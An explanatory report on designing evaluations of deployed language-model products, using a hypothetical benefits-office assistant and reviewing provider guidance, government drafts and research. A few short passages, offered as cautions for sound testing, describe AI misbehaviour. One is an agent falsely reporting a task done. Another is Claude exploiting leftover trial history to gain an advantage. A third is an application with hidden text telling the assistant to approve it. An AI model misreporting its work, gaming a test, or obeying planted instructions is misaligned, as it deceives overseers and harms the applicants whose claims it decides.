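# Designing and repeating evaluations of deployed language models, from provider guidance to high-stakes government use

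## What an evaluation of a deployed model consists of

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes text as input and produces text in response. Companies and public bodies build these models into products such as chatbots, coding assistants and tools that read and sort documents. An evaluation of a deployed model, which developers usually shorten to "eval", is a structured test of one of these products. The tester gives the system a set of inputs, records what it does and scores the results against stated criteria.

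Tests for ordinary software rely on the same input producing the same output. Language models often produce different outputs from the same input, so OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, calls traditional software testing insufficient for them.

People also always use a model as part of a larger system. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, lists the usual parts of an application: a filter on user input, a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), a store of outside documents, the model, and a filter on the output. The deployed system consists of these parts plus its tools, its settings and the servers that run it.

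### The parts of a test

Suppose a public benefits office receives more applications than its caseworkers can read promptly, so it sets up an assistant that runs on a commercial language model. The assistant reads each application and its attached documents, looks up the benefit's rules, and enters one of three labels in the office's case system: "eligible", "not eligible" or "needs a caseworker". Before relying on the assistant, the office tests it on 400 past applications whose correct labels it already knows. Some of these are correctly labeled "needs a caseworker" because documents are missing or contradict each other, so nobody could have decided the claim from the file alone.

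Each of the 400 is a **test case**, which is an input together with its success criterion. The input is the application as it arrived, including the payslips. The criterion is that the assistant's label matches the known label. Other writers call a test case a task, a test item or a sample.

One attempt at one test case is a **trial**, and one pass through the whole set is a **run**. If the office puts every application through the assistant once, it has done one run of 400 trials; five runs would make 2,000. Repetition is worthwhile because the same application may get a different label the second time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, uses "testing run" more broadly in its July 2026 guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, to mean a whole set of evaluations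 across several areas.

A **grader** scores the trial. Here, a few lines of code can compare the two labels. If 360 of the 400 match in the first run, the score is 90%. The office may also want to check whether the explanation the assistant writes for the caseworker makes sense. That would need a person, or a second language model with written scoring instructions (a model grader). A test case can have several graders.

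The **transcript** is the full record of a trial, including the documents the assistant opened, the rules it looked up, the intermediate steps and the final output. It matters even when the score is good because, as IMDA warns, an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents. For example, the benefits assistant might correctly label someone "not eligible" while applying last year's income limit. The grader would pass it, and the fault would stay hidden until the assistant assessed an applicant whose income fell between the old limit and the new one.

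The **outcome** is the actual state of things when the trial ends, which may differ from what the system reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) that books flights. The agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the benefits office, the assistant might write that it has passed an application to a caseworker when the application is in nobody's queue. A grader that read only the closing message would mark that as a success, so the office's grader should check the label and the queue in the case system.

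The **harness** is the software that runs the evaluation. It presents the 400 applications, runs the assistant on each, stores the transcripts, calls the grader and adds up the scores. Many researchers also use "harness" for the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, by feeding it information and carrying out its tool calls. That software is part of the product rather than the test, and calling it a **scaffold**, its other common name, avoids the confusion.

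### A benchmark of a model and a test of a product

OpenAI notes that "evals" can mean industry benchmarks, which compare models in isolation, or the tests developers write for their own applications. MMLU is a well-known industry benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and physics. A high score is evidence of broad knowledge. But the benefits office needs to know whether its assistant can read a badly photographed payslip and apply one particular income limit, and MMLU provides almost no evidence about that.

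Public benchmarks could still help the office cut a long list of candidate models to two or three before it builds anything. IMDA also values them as a common reference point between similar applications, provided the benchmark is well designed and represents the developer's own setting. The office is unlikely to find such a benchmark for a model that sorts claims for a single benefit in one country.

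People who test real products seem to have reached the same view. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, matched 17 organisations that had built applications on language models with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms had to test the application and not just the underlying model. They rarely used off-the-shelf benchmark data, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to outside users. The foundation says applications need their own tests because made-up information is far less acceptable in a hospital tool than in a staff helpdesk, and because a product that connects a model to existing databases and processes can fail in more places. The pilot is good evidence of what practitioners chose to do, but weaker evidence that their choices caught more faults, because the foundation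 did not ask to see the test results.

### Why one model scores differently in two products

Suppose two vendors offer the benefits office assistants based on the same model. Vendor A's product gives the model the whole application and the relevant chapter of the rules. To save money, Vendor B's product gives it only the first few pages and three passages that a search tool selects. If an important payslip is on page nine, the model in B's product never receives it and can't take it into account, however capable the model is.

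Scaffolds differ in, among other things, how they word instructions, which tools they offer, how they shorten a long history, what they do after an error and when they stop. These differences can have a large effect on scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test. The model scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. That difference of 9.5 points is larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that, according to the paper, researchers often present as meaningful advances in a model.

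The best scaffold can depend on the task, so a buyer cannot assume that one will be best for everything. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in each of four scaffolds on the same tasks, with four attempts at each task. On 45 software repair tasks, the model MiniMax M3 averaged 62.78 out of 100 in a scaffold called OpenCode and 30.56 in Codex CLI. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, it scored 21.00 in OpenCode and 87.00 in Codex CLI. The choice of scaffold also changed which model scored higher. On the repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI but lost to it by 30 points in OpenCode.

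In a small test, some of what looks like a scaffold effect may be ordinary variation between runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 simulated customer-service tasks fell from 0.667 to 0.400 when the scaffold changed, a difference of four tasks. But when another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was rerun with nothing changed, its score went from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. The gaps that Zhang and colleagues found for MiniMax M3 are much harder to attribute to chance.

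A model's score can depend on the company hosting it as well as on the scaffold. Many open models are available from several hosts, and Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that scores varied with the host for every open model it tried. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. In one case, the setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, never reached the host, so the low, medium and high settings performed the same.

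Something similar can happen within a single product over time. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes to the product. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected.

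*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing across several scaffolds if the question is about the model, and treating the scaffold as part of what is being measured if the question is about the deployed system. The benefits office is asking about a deployed system, so it should test the assistant exactly as its staff will use it. It should not expect the 90% figure to apply to another vendor's product, even one that uses the same model.

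### Capability tests and regression tests

A capability test measures what a system can do, while a regression test checks that it still does what it did before. Anthropic suggests that a capability test should start with a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, and a regression test with a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop is a sign that something has broken.

If the assistant struggles with self-employed applicants, whose income varies from month to month, the office could collect 50 of their applications as a capability test. A score of 14 out of 50 would be disappointing but useful, because it would show the developers where the assistant needs work. For a regression test, the office would collect applications that the assistant consistently sorts correctly, and rerun them whenever someone edits the instructions or changes the model. If the assistant eventually sorts the self-employed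 cases just as consistently, the office can move them into the regression set.

The office can use the 400 past applications for either purpose. The first run measures how well the assistant sorts claims, and repeating the same 400 after a change serves as a regression test. They are slightly awkward as a regression test because a fall in the score from 360 to 355 could mean that the change made the assistant worse, or it could be due to chance.

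A regression test also detects changes only in the behaviour that its cases exercise. Anthropic tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks before adding it to Claude Code, and the evaluations it chose showed no regressions. After user complaints prompted an investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

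### Other ways to find out how a system behaves

Automated tests are therefore one of several sources of evidence. The strengths and weaknesses in the table come from Anthropic's comparison of methods, and the middle column applies each method to the invented benefits office.

| Method | In the benefits office | A strength | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Run the 400 past applications through the assistant | Fast to repeat, with no effect on real users | False confidence if the cases do not match real use |
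| Production monitoring | Track labels, errors and delays on live applications | Shows real behaviour at scale | Problems reach users before the office learns of them |
| A/B tests | Send live applications at random to one of two versions and compare results | Measures actual results for users | Slow, and needs a lot of traffic |
| User feedback | Collect complaints from applicants and caseworkers | Turns up problems that nobody anticipated | Sparse, and comes from a self-selected group |
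| Transcript review | Have staff read full records of individual trials | Catches subtle faults that automated checks miss | Takes a lot of time and does not scale |
| Human studies | Have trained raters grade a sample of explanations | High-quality judgement on subjective questions | Expensive and slow |

Some of these methods suit a benefits office less well than a shop. Monitoring will show how many people the assistant labels "not eligible" each week, but not which labels are wrong, because live applications do not come with correct answers. The office may learn of a mistake only when someone appeals, and many people who are wrongly refused will never appeal. A/B testing is uncomfortable because the office would deliberately handle similar claims differently. Testing on the 400 old applications avoids both problems, which is a good reason to start there.

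However, they leave out the caseworkers. If a caseworker reviews each label before it takes effect, the office needs to know how well the person and the assistant decide together, which it cannot learn from the assistant's score alone. A caseworker might catch most of the assistant's errors, or might come to trust it and accept them. The office could find out with a human uplift study, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines as a measurement of whether AI makes people better at a task than they would be under the status quo. The office would give comparable applications to caseworkers with and without the assistant and compare their decisions. Guidance on such studies is still being developed. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, invites public comment on a draft ("SI", for "super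 intelligence", is the current US administration's name for AI).

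## What model providers advise developers to do

OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models that many products run on, and both publish guides to testing those products. In the guides, the companies mostly pass on what has worked for them and their customers, without the data behind it or the experimental detail that a research paper would include. A number in a guide, such as how many test cases to start with, is a suggestion based on experience, and readers usually can't check how the company arrived at it.

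### OpenAI's five steps

In *Evaluation best practices*, OpenAI splits the work into five steps. The benefits office could follow them like this:

1. Define the objective. The office writes down what success means. It might require the assistant to match the known label on 95% of applications, and almost never to label an eligible person "not eligible".
2. Collect the dataset. OpenAI suggests drawing on live inputs, historical records, cases written by experts and synthetic cases, and including typical, unusual and adversarial ones. An adversarial application might contain white text on a white background that tells the assistant to approve it.
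3. Define the metrics. The office decides how to turn the results into numbers.
4. Run and compare. The office tests the assistant, changes something and tests again.
5. Evaluate continuously. The office reruns the test on every change, watches live applications for new kinds of inconsistent behaviour, and keeps adding test cases.

Good metrics are hard to choose, and OpenAI's own examples have problems. For a tool that summarizes transcripts, OpenAI proposes a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.40 and a coherence score of at least 80%, measured on 1,000 held-out transcripts (not used while building the tool). ROUGE-L measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. In a common form, the score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in the two summaries.

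Suppose the reference is "The applicant lost her job in March" and the tool writes "The applicant became unemployed in March". The sentences have 13 words in total and share four in the same order. Each shared word is counted once in each sentence, so the score is 8/13, or 0.62. If the tool instead writes "The applicant lost her job in May", the score rises to 12/14, or 0.86, even though the month is wrong and the error could change what she is owed.

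The coherence score, which comes from a model-grading method called G-Eval, probably wouldn't reflect the mistake either, because a summary with the wrong month can still be coherent. OpenAI gives relevance and accuracy as the objective of this example, but a tool could meet the thresholds for both scores while regularly getting dates wrong. Elsewhere in the same guide, OpenAI warns against relying solely on academic metrics such as BLEU, which is closely related to ROUGE.

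For a tool that answers questions from documents, OpenAI proposes context recall of at least 0.85, context precision above 0.7, and positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. Context recall is the share of the necessary information that the search step finds. Context precision is, roughly, the share of the retrieved passages that are relevant. If deciding a claim requires four facts and the search finds three, recall for that claim is 0.75. If the search returns ten passages and six are relevant, precision is 0.6.

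Low recall is a more serious problem for the benefits office than low precision, because it leaves the model to decide without a fact it needs, while low precision only adds irrelevant text. The office would probably want recall well above 0.85. OpenAI gives no reasons for its thresholds, so I would treat them as examples rather than standards.

### Where variability enters a system

OpenAI advises developers to find where variability enters their system and test at those points. It describes four designs, using an online shop as the example. The table applies them to the benefits office.

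| Design | In the benefits office | Where variability enters | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | The model reads an application and returns a label | The inputs and the model's output | Whether it follows its instructions and the label is right |
| Workflow | One call extracts the income, another compares it with the limit, and a third writes the explanation | The same places, over several calls | Each call separately |
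| Single agent | The model chooses whether to search the rules, open an attachment or request a document | Also the choice of tools | Whether it picks the right tool and gives it the right details, such as the case number |
| Several agents | One agent sorts applications and passes self-employed cases to a specialist agent | Also the handoffs | Whether each case reaches the right agent |

OpenAI says that workflows add no new kind of variability. Each call in a workflow is still another chance for error. If three calls are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, then the workflow is right about 91% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97). OpenAI recommends moving to several agents only when evaluations show they are needed.

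A correct final answer can also hide errors in the steps that led to it. In a worked example, OpenAI builds a system that checks photographed expense receipts. One model call extracts the details, and a second decides whether an accountant should audit the expense. The rules require an audit if the total is over $50, the purchase is unrelated to travel, the arithmetic is wrong or someone has written an "X" on the receipt. On a Walmart receipt for $54.96, the first call misread some of the prices, so the items no longer added up. The second call reported no arithmetic error, but it still correctly sent the receipt for audit because the purchase was over $50 and unrelated to travel.

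Testing only the final decision would have missed both mistakes, so OpenAI tests the extraction, the decision given the extracted details, and the whole process. The test of the second call counts a decision as correct if it follows from the details the call received, even when those details are wrong. Otherwise, developers could end up training the model to ignore its inputs.

The receipts example also covers the common problem of having plenty of inputs but no correct labels. OpenAI's solution is to run an early version of the system and have experts correct its answers. This saves the experts time, but people who correct a draft may leave in mistakes they would not have made themselves. The benefits office could check for this by having a second caseworker label some applications without seeing the draft.

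OpenAI then puts a dollar value on each kind of error, so that the team fixes the expensive ones first. This works for receipts because the company pays for most of its own mistakes. In the benefits office, the person wrongly refused bears the loss, so if the office counted only its own costs, a wrongful refusal could look like a saving.

### OpenAI's version for managers

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) presents similar advice to business leaders under the heading "Specify, Measure, Improve".

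To specify, a small team of engineers and experts in the job writes down what the system is for and what success looks like at each decision point. The team collects dozens of example inputs with the outputs it wants, which OpenAI calls a golden set. It also reviews 50 to 100 outputs from an early version and sorts the errors into types. The benefits office might find that most errors come from misread payslips and only a few from outdated rules, and would then know to work on payslips first.

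To measure performance, the team tests the system in conditions close to real use, including rare cases where mistakes have serious consequences. An expert regularly audits any model graders. To improve the system, the team logs what it does in live use, sends uncertain or high-stakes cases to experts, and adds their judgements to the test set.

The most useful part of this guidance for a public office is OpenAI's advice that technical teams should not decide alone what good performance is. An engineer may not know that a gap in someone's payslips often means unpaid leave, but a caseworker probably will.

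OpenAI calls these product-specific tests "contextual evals", and admits that nobody has yet settled on definitive methods for them.

### Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's January 2026 guide for people who build agents goes into more detail about individual test cases. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures, because teams often put off testing when they think they need hundreds. Early in development, a single change often makes a large difference, so a small set is enough to show it. More mature systems may need larger and harder sets.

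With a test set of 50 applications, the benefits office could tell that a new instruction had broken half of its payslip readings. But the same set would be nearly useless for telling an assistant that is 88% accurate from one that is 92% accurate, because a score of 90% on 50 cases has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Anthropic suggests looking for failures in bug reports, support requests and the checks that developers already do by hand. Each test case should be clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. It should also have a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader. If a typing error made the office's grader look for "needs a casworker", every correct answer to those cases would fail. Running the reference solution would reveal the error before anyone blamed the assistant. If a strong model fails a case every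 time in many trials, Anthropic first suspects that the case is faulty.

A test set also needs cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. Anthropic learned this while building web search for its Claude chatbot. If a team tests only whether the model searches when it should, it may produce a model that searches for almost everything. Anthropic therefore included questions that call for a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. If the benefits office tested only applications that should go to a caseworker, an assistant that sent every application to a caseworker would score 100%.

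Each trial should start from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier trials. Similarly, if the benefits office's harness does not clear the case system between runs, the assistant may open an application and find the label it entered last time. The runs would then agree far more than they should.

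Anthropic prefers to score with code where possible, with models where code won't work, and with people for occasional checks. It recommends letting a model grader answer "Unknown" and using a separate grader for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. It also prefers to grade the result rather than require an exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't expect.

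I think the benefits office should be careful with that last piece of advice. Grading only the result would miss the earlier problem of an assistant that applies last year's income limit. The office could require the assistant to open the current rules without dictating when.

Anthropic's staff regularly read transcripts and don't accept a score until someone has done so. Once a capability test has become a regression test, the team needs harder cases to measure further improvement. Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks and the model had improved on longer ones. Anthropic also found that test sets need clear owners. It has a dedicated team for the shared software, while product teams and experts write most of the cases.

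### Where the two companies agree and differ

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A mix of live, historical, expert and synthetic cases that matches real use | 20 to 50 real failures to start with, then larger and harder sets |
| Graders | Code, models and people; for model graders, pass/fail or a choice between two answers | Code where possible, then models, with people to check them |
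| Number of trials | None given | Several per case, with no recommended number |
| Uncertainty | No margins of error | No margins of error, but a warning that small effects need more cases |
| Version changes | Rerun on every change | Rerun on every change to the agent and every model upgrade |
| High-stakes use | No separate procedure | A brief note that human studies in law, finance and healthcare need experts |

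OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to write their own tests, start early, check model graders against human judgement and keep adding cases. Their advice on test data differs. OpenAI warns against test sets that do not reflect real traffic, while Anthropic tells developers to start from failures, which are unrepresentative by design. The benefits office needs both kinds of set, because past failures will help it fix the assistant, but it needs a representative sample to measure how often the assistant is wrong.

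Neither company gives enough help with variation between runs. OpenAI acknowledges the variation but sets thresholds as if one run were enough to show whether they had been met. If the summarizing tool scores 0.41 on Monday and 0.39 on Tuesday, a developer who follows the guide won't know whether it has met the 0.40 threshold. Anthropic recommends repeated trials and suggests pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed, for products that have to work every time. But it doesn't say how many trials are enough, or how to tell a real difference between two scores from chance.

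The advice on version changes is clearer. OpenAI's *Model optimization* tells developers to measure constantly because behaviour changes between model snapshots (dated, fixed versions of a model) and between model families. Results can also change because of something the provider does, even if the customer changes nothing. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on September 25, 2026 the company fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. OpenAI recommended that customers who use images rerun their evaluations, which would include a benefits office that used either model to read photographed payslips.

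The biggest gap in both guides is high-stakes use. They present testing mainly as a way to improve a product. OpenAI's advice to managers about rare cases where errors have serious consequences is helpful, but neither guide covers how to check whether errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants, how to handle appeals, or who should have authority to approve the system.

### The closure of OpenAI's Evals platform

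Parts of OpenAI's guidance are already out of date. The April 2026 version of *Evaluation best practices* tells developers to run their tests on Evals, OpenAI's hosted testing platform. On June 3, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals. According to OpenAI's guide to the platform, existing users would be able to read their tests but not change them from October 31, and the platform would shut down on November 30. OpenAI's list of retired products showed Evals as read-only in November. The company had also added a notice to *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), its announcement of tools for building agents, saying that Evals would be unavailable from November 30.

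OpenAI promised access to existing material only during the transition, so anyone who had not copied their tests by November 30 has probably lost them. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains that the platform could also run other companies' models, so tests of those models are affected too.

OpenAI recommends moving to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) describes how to rebuild a test by manually copying the prompts, test cases and scoring rules into a new file. It warns that scores based on text similarity may differ in the new tool, and advises developers to check rebuilt graders, especially model graders, before using them to detect regressions.

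On OpenAI's community forum, cboisen wrote in *Deprecation notice* that the migration guide mentioned a button for exporting a test in a form that Promptfoo could run, but the button was missing. The only export available appeared to be a data file. Another user replied that such a file holds the results of a finished run and is not enough to recreate the test. A benefits office with only this file might be able to prove that its assistant scored 90% in May, but be unable to repeat the test in December.

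Gonzales (2026) points out in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, especially if the release software still shows a green light. The office could prevent this by blocking any new version of the assistant until the release software has counted 400 scored trials. It should also keep its own copies of the applications, correct labels, grader instructions, settings and transcripts, whichever platform it uses.

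OpenAI is also retiring the models it names as graders. The April 2026 version of the guide suggests o3 and mentions GPT-4.1 as a strong judge, but OpenAI will retire o3 on December 11, 2026 and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months. If the office has been using o3 to grade the assistant's explanations, it should have o3 and the replacement grade the same stored explanations before o3 is retired. Otherwise, it won't know whether a change in the score comes from the assistant or from the grader.

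### Commercial interest and practical knowledge

Both companies earn more money when customers use their models more. Anthropic tells readers that teams with good tests can upgrade to a new model in days, while their competitors need weeks. OpenAI promises managers a better return on investment and points them to its own platform, which it decided to close less than seven months later. It recommends replacing the platform with Promptfoo, whose developers have announced that they are joining OpenAI. They say the tool will stay open source and keep supporting other companies' models.

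I don't think this makes the advice bad. A good test set also makes it easier for customers to switch to a competitor, so the companies are not simply steering people toward their own products. They have seen far more attempts at testing than most of their customers have. Some of Anthropic's most convincing advice comes from its own mistakes, such as letting Claude see the results of earlier trials.

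The commercial interest probably shows more in which problems the companies choose to discuss. In most of Anthropic's examples of faulty tests, the fault had made a Claude model look worse than it was. In one, Opus 4.5's score on the CORE-Bench benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after Anthropic fixed the errors and used a less restrictive scaffold. These corrections may well be right, but a team that looks for faults only among failed trials can only raise its score. If the benefits office reviews its 40 failures and finds that ten were correct, its score rises from 90% to 92.5%. It might also have found ten undeserved passes among the other 360 if it had looked. The office should therefore read a sample of both failures and passes.

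Neither guide describes a result that should lead a customer to give up on the project, and neither puts much weight on whether the people affected are better off. Organisations that don't sell models have given that question more attention. The Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* describes a playbook for testing AI products in poorer countries, which the center published with the Agency Fund and IDinsight. In its introduction, *About this playbook*, the three organisations write that technical teams often overlook impact, while people who study impact may neglect the technology. The first of their framework's four levels covers whether the AI system performs as intended, and a later one covers whether the product improves people's lives. For the benefits office, measuring that improvement would mean finding out whether eligible people get their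 money sooner and whether fewer of them are wrongly refused.

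## Making a test that measures what it is meant to measure

Before the benefits office relies on its assistant's score of 90%, it needs to know what the number measures. Suppose the known labels are caseworkers' past decisions, and those caseworkers were too strict with people whose income varies from month to month. An assistant that copied their strictness would score higher than one that applied the rules correctly, because the score would measure agreement with past caseworkers rather than whether decisions were correct.

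Validity has two parts. **Construct validity** is the degree to which a test's score reflects the concept it is meant to measure. NIST gives the example of claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured how accurately it answers maths problems. **External validity** is the degree to which the test's results predict behaviour in real use.

A test can have correct labels but unrepresentative cases. The office could correct the labels by having senior caseworkers decide all 400 claims again. But if the 400 applications are all clean typed forms, and a third of live applications arrive as phone photographs, the score will still be a poor guide to how the assistant performs in use.

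Published benchmarks often have problems of both kinds. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of concepts with contested meanings, such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept.

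### The NIST draft and the International Network's guide

Two public documents explain how to evaluate models better. In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide for outside organisations that test models, which builds on NIST's draft.

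AI 800-2 is probably still a draft. NIST accepted comments until March 31, 2026, including Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which drew on research into the reliability of agents. The Network's July guide still links to the January draft, and in early December the responsible NIST centre's news list had no final version. The list is weak evidence, since it doesn't seem to include the announcement of the draft either. A final version might have a different number, because NIST numbered its November draft on human uplift SP 2400-801.

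Neither document fits the benefits office exactly. According to Smith's summary of the draft in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), automated benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well where people are part of the process. The office's task is structured and mostly verifiable, but the income limit changes every year and a caseworker reviews the labels. The Network assumes that the tester will use an existing test and doesn't explain how to build one. A third document, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), may eventually be more useful to the office. It announces a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The comment period for that draft closed in October.

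### Purpose, concept and cases

The Network tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose or write any tests. The office might want to choose between two models, find out what to fix, or decide whether the assistant is good enough to use. These purposes call for different tests. Choosing between models requires cases hard enough that the models get different scores. Deciding whether to use the assistant requires cases that resemble its real workload, even if most are easy.

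Next, the evaluator defines the concept. The Network asks evaluators to make the definition precise, state what it leaves out, and measure any components separately. "Sorts applications correctly" has at least four components: reading the documents, finding the current rules, applying them, and recognising when the file is incomplete. An assistant that reads payslips badly and one that applies the rules badly could both score 90%, but the office would have to fix them differently.

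A test can also measure things the evaluator did not intend. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can be a challenge in itself. If the assistant writes "Not eligible." with a full stop and the grader's code expects no full stop, the office is partly testing punctuation. That is a flaw if the office wants to know how well the model understands the rules, but not if it is testing the deployed system and the case system would reject the label, leaving the application unprocessed.

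The tester then chooses the cases. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, which means drawing cases at random from the whole population or from chosen groups within it. In their review, 12% of benchmarks took all their cases from easily available data, which can introduce a hidden bias. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. The benefits office would make a similar mistake if it tested only on claims that it had closed within a week.

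Stratified sampling is useful when an important group is small. Suppose self-employed people make up 5% of applicants. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, so the office deliberately draws 100 self-employed applicants and 300 others. The assistant gets 75 of the 100 right and 285 of the 300. Its score is still 360 out of 400, or 90%, but that is no longer an estimate of its accuracy on the real workload. For that, the office has to weight each group by its true share:

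(0.05 × 75%) + (0.95 × 95%) = 94%

The office should report the two separate figures along with the 94%, because the overall number alone would not show that the assistant gets a quarter of self-employed applicants wrong.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

After choosing its cases, the office has to decide on a protocol, the full set of procedures for running and scoring the test. The Network, following NIST, says a protocol should aim to produce comparable results, test under conditions that resemble real use, and keep costs under control. The first two aims can conflict, and evaluators disagree about how to handle that.

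If the office is choosing between two models, it could give both the same prompt, settings and tools. Any difference in score would then come from the models, and nobody could favour one by working harder on its prompt. Another tester could also repeat the comparison.

The objection is that the same prompt may suit one model better than the other. The Network points out that if a prompt works badly on a model, you learn little about what the model could do with a suitable one. The same is true of scaffolds, as Zhang and colleagues found with MiniMax M3.

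The alternative is to find the best settings for each model, which evaluators call capability elicitation. This matters most when evaluators want to know what a model is capable of, such as whether it could help someone attack a computer network. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that result was a lower bound. But tuning also makes a score depend partly on the tester's skill and patience. A tester who has worked with one model for a year will probably get better results from it than from an unfamiliar model.

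OpenAI argues that the set-up of an evaluation should depend on the claim it is meant to support. To show that one system outperforms another, evaluators should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance. To show the most a system can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably try. This is sensible, though OpenAI proposes its own Codex CLI as a possible shared scaffold for coding agents, the same scaffold in which MiniMax M3 did so badly on repairs.

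The Network separates producing answers from grading them. Graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, while prompts and settings may differ if the purpose requires it. For the benefits office, tuned prompts are probably better, because its developers will tune the prompt of whichever model it buys. They could spend the same number of days on each model and then grade both the same way. If the office has nobody to tune prompts, the score with the vendor's default prompt is a better guide to how well the model will perform there.

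### Keeping the final cases separate

Tuning a prompt on the test cases also biases the reported score upward. Suppose the developers try 20 versions of the prompt on the same 100 applications, and all 20 are really 90% accurate. Some will score above 90% by luck and others below. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 95% on average. The developers would pick that version and report 95%, although it is no better than the rest. Similar prompts tend to fail on the same cases, so the effect would usually be smaller than this.

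The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the cases into three sets with no overlap:

| Set | Rough size | Use | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 cases | Trying things by hand and reading the outputs | 4 applications |
| Tuning | 70–80% of cases | Comparing prompts and settings | 300 applications |
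| Final | 20–30% of cases | The reported score, after tuning has ended | 96 applications |

Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. If the office tests on it, dislikes the result, changes the prompt and tests again, the final set has become part of the tuning set, and the office needs fresh cases.

The proportions are a rule of thumb, and they may not suit this office. With 96 final applications, the margin of error on a score of 90% is about six points either way, compared with three for all 400. The Network notes that the number of tuning cases usually matters more than the percentage. If 100 applications are enough to choose a prompt, the office could keep 296 for the final score. It should also put repeat applications from the same household into the same set, or the assistant's developers may tune on documents that reappear in the final test.

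### Code, people and models as graders

Code is the cheapest and most repeatable grader, and it works well for the office's three labels. Bean and colleagues found that 81% of benchmarks used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, while 17% used model graders. But code can reject acceptable answers when there are many of them. The Network also warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to measure whatever machines can score easily. The office could test the labels thoroughly but barely test the explanations, which refused applicants need in order to appeal.

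Experts can judge explanations, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. When two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers assessed the same papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected from random answers. On a yes/no question, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time.

Model graders are much faster than people and can handle free text, but Anthropic warns that they may grade the same answer differently on different occasions. When a model grader compares two answers, their order can affect its choice, and it tends to favour longer answers. The office can deal with the order effect by running each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counting a win only if the grader picks the same explanation both times. To check for a bias towards length, the office can pad some explanations with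 harmless repetition and see whether their grades go up.

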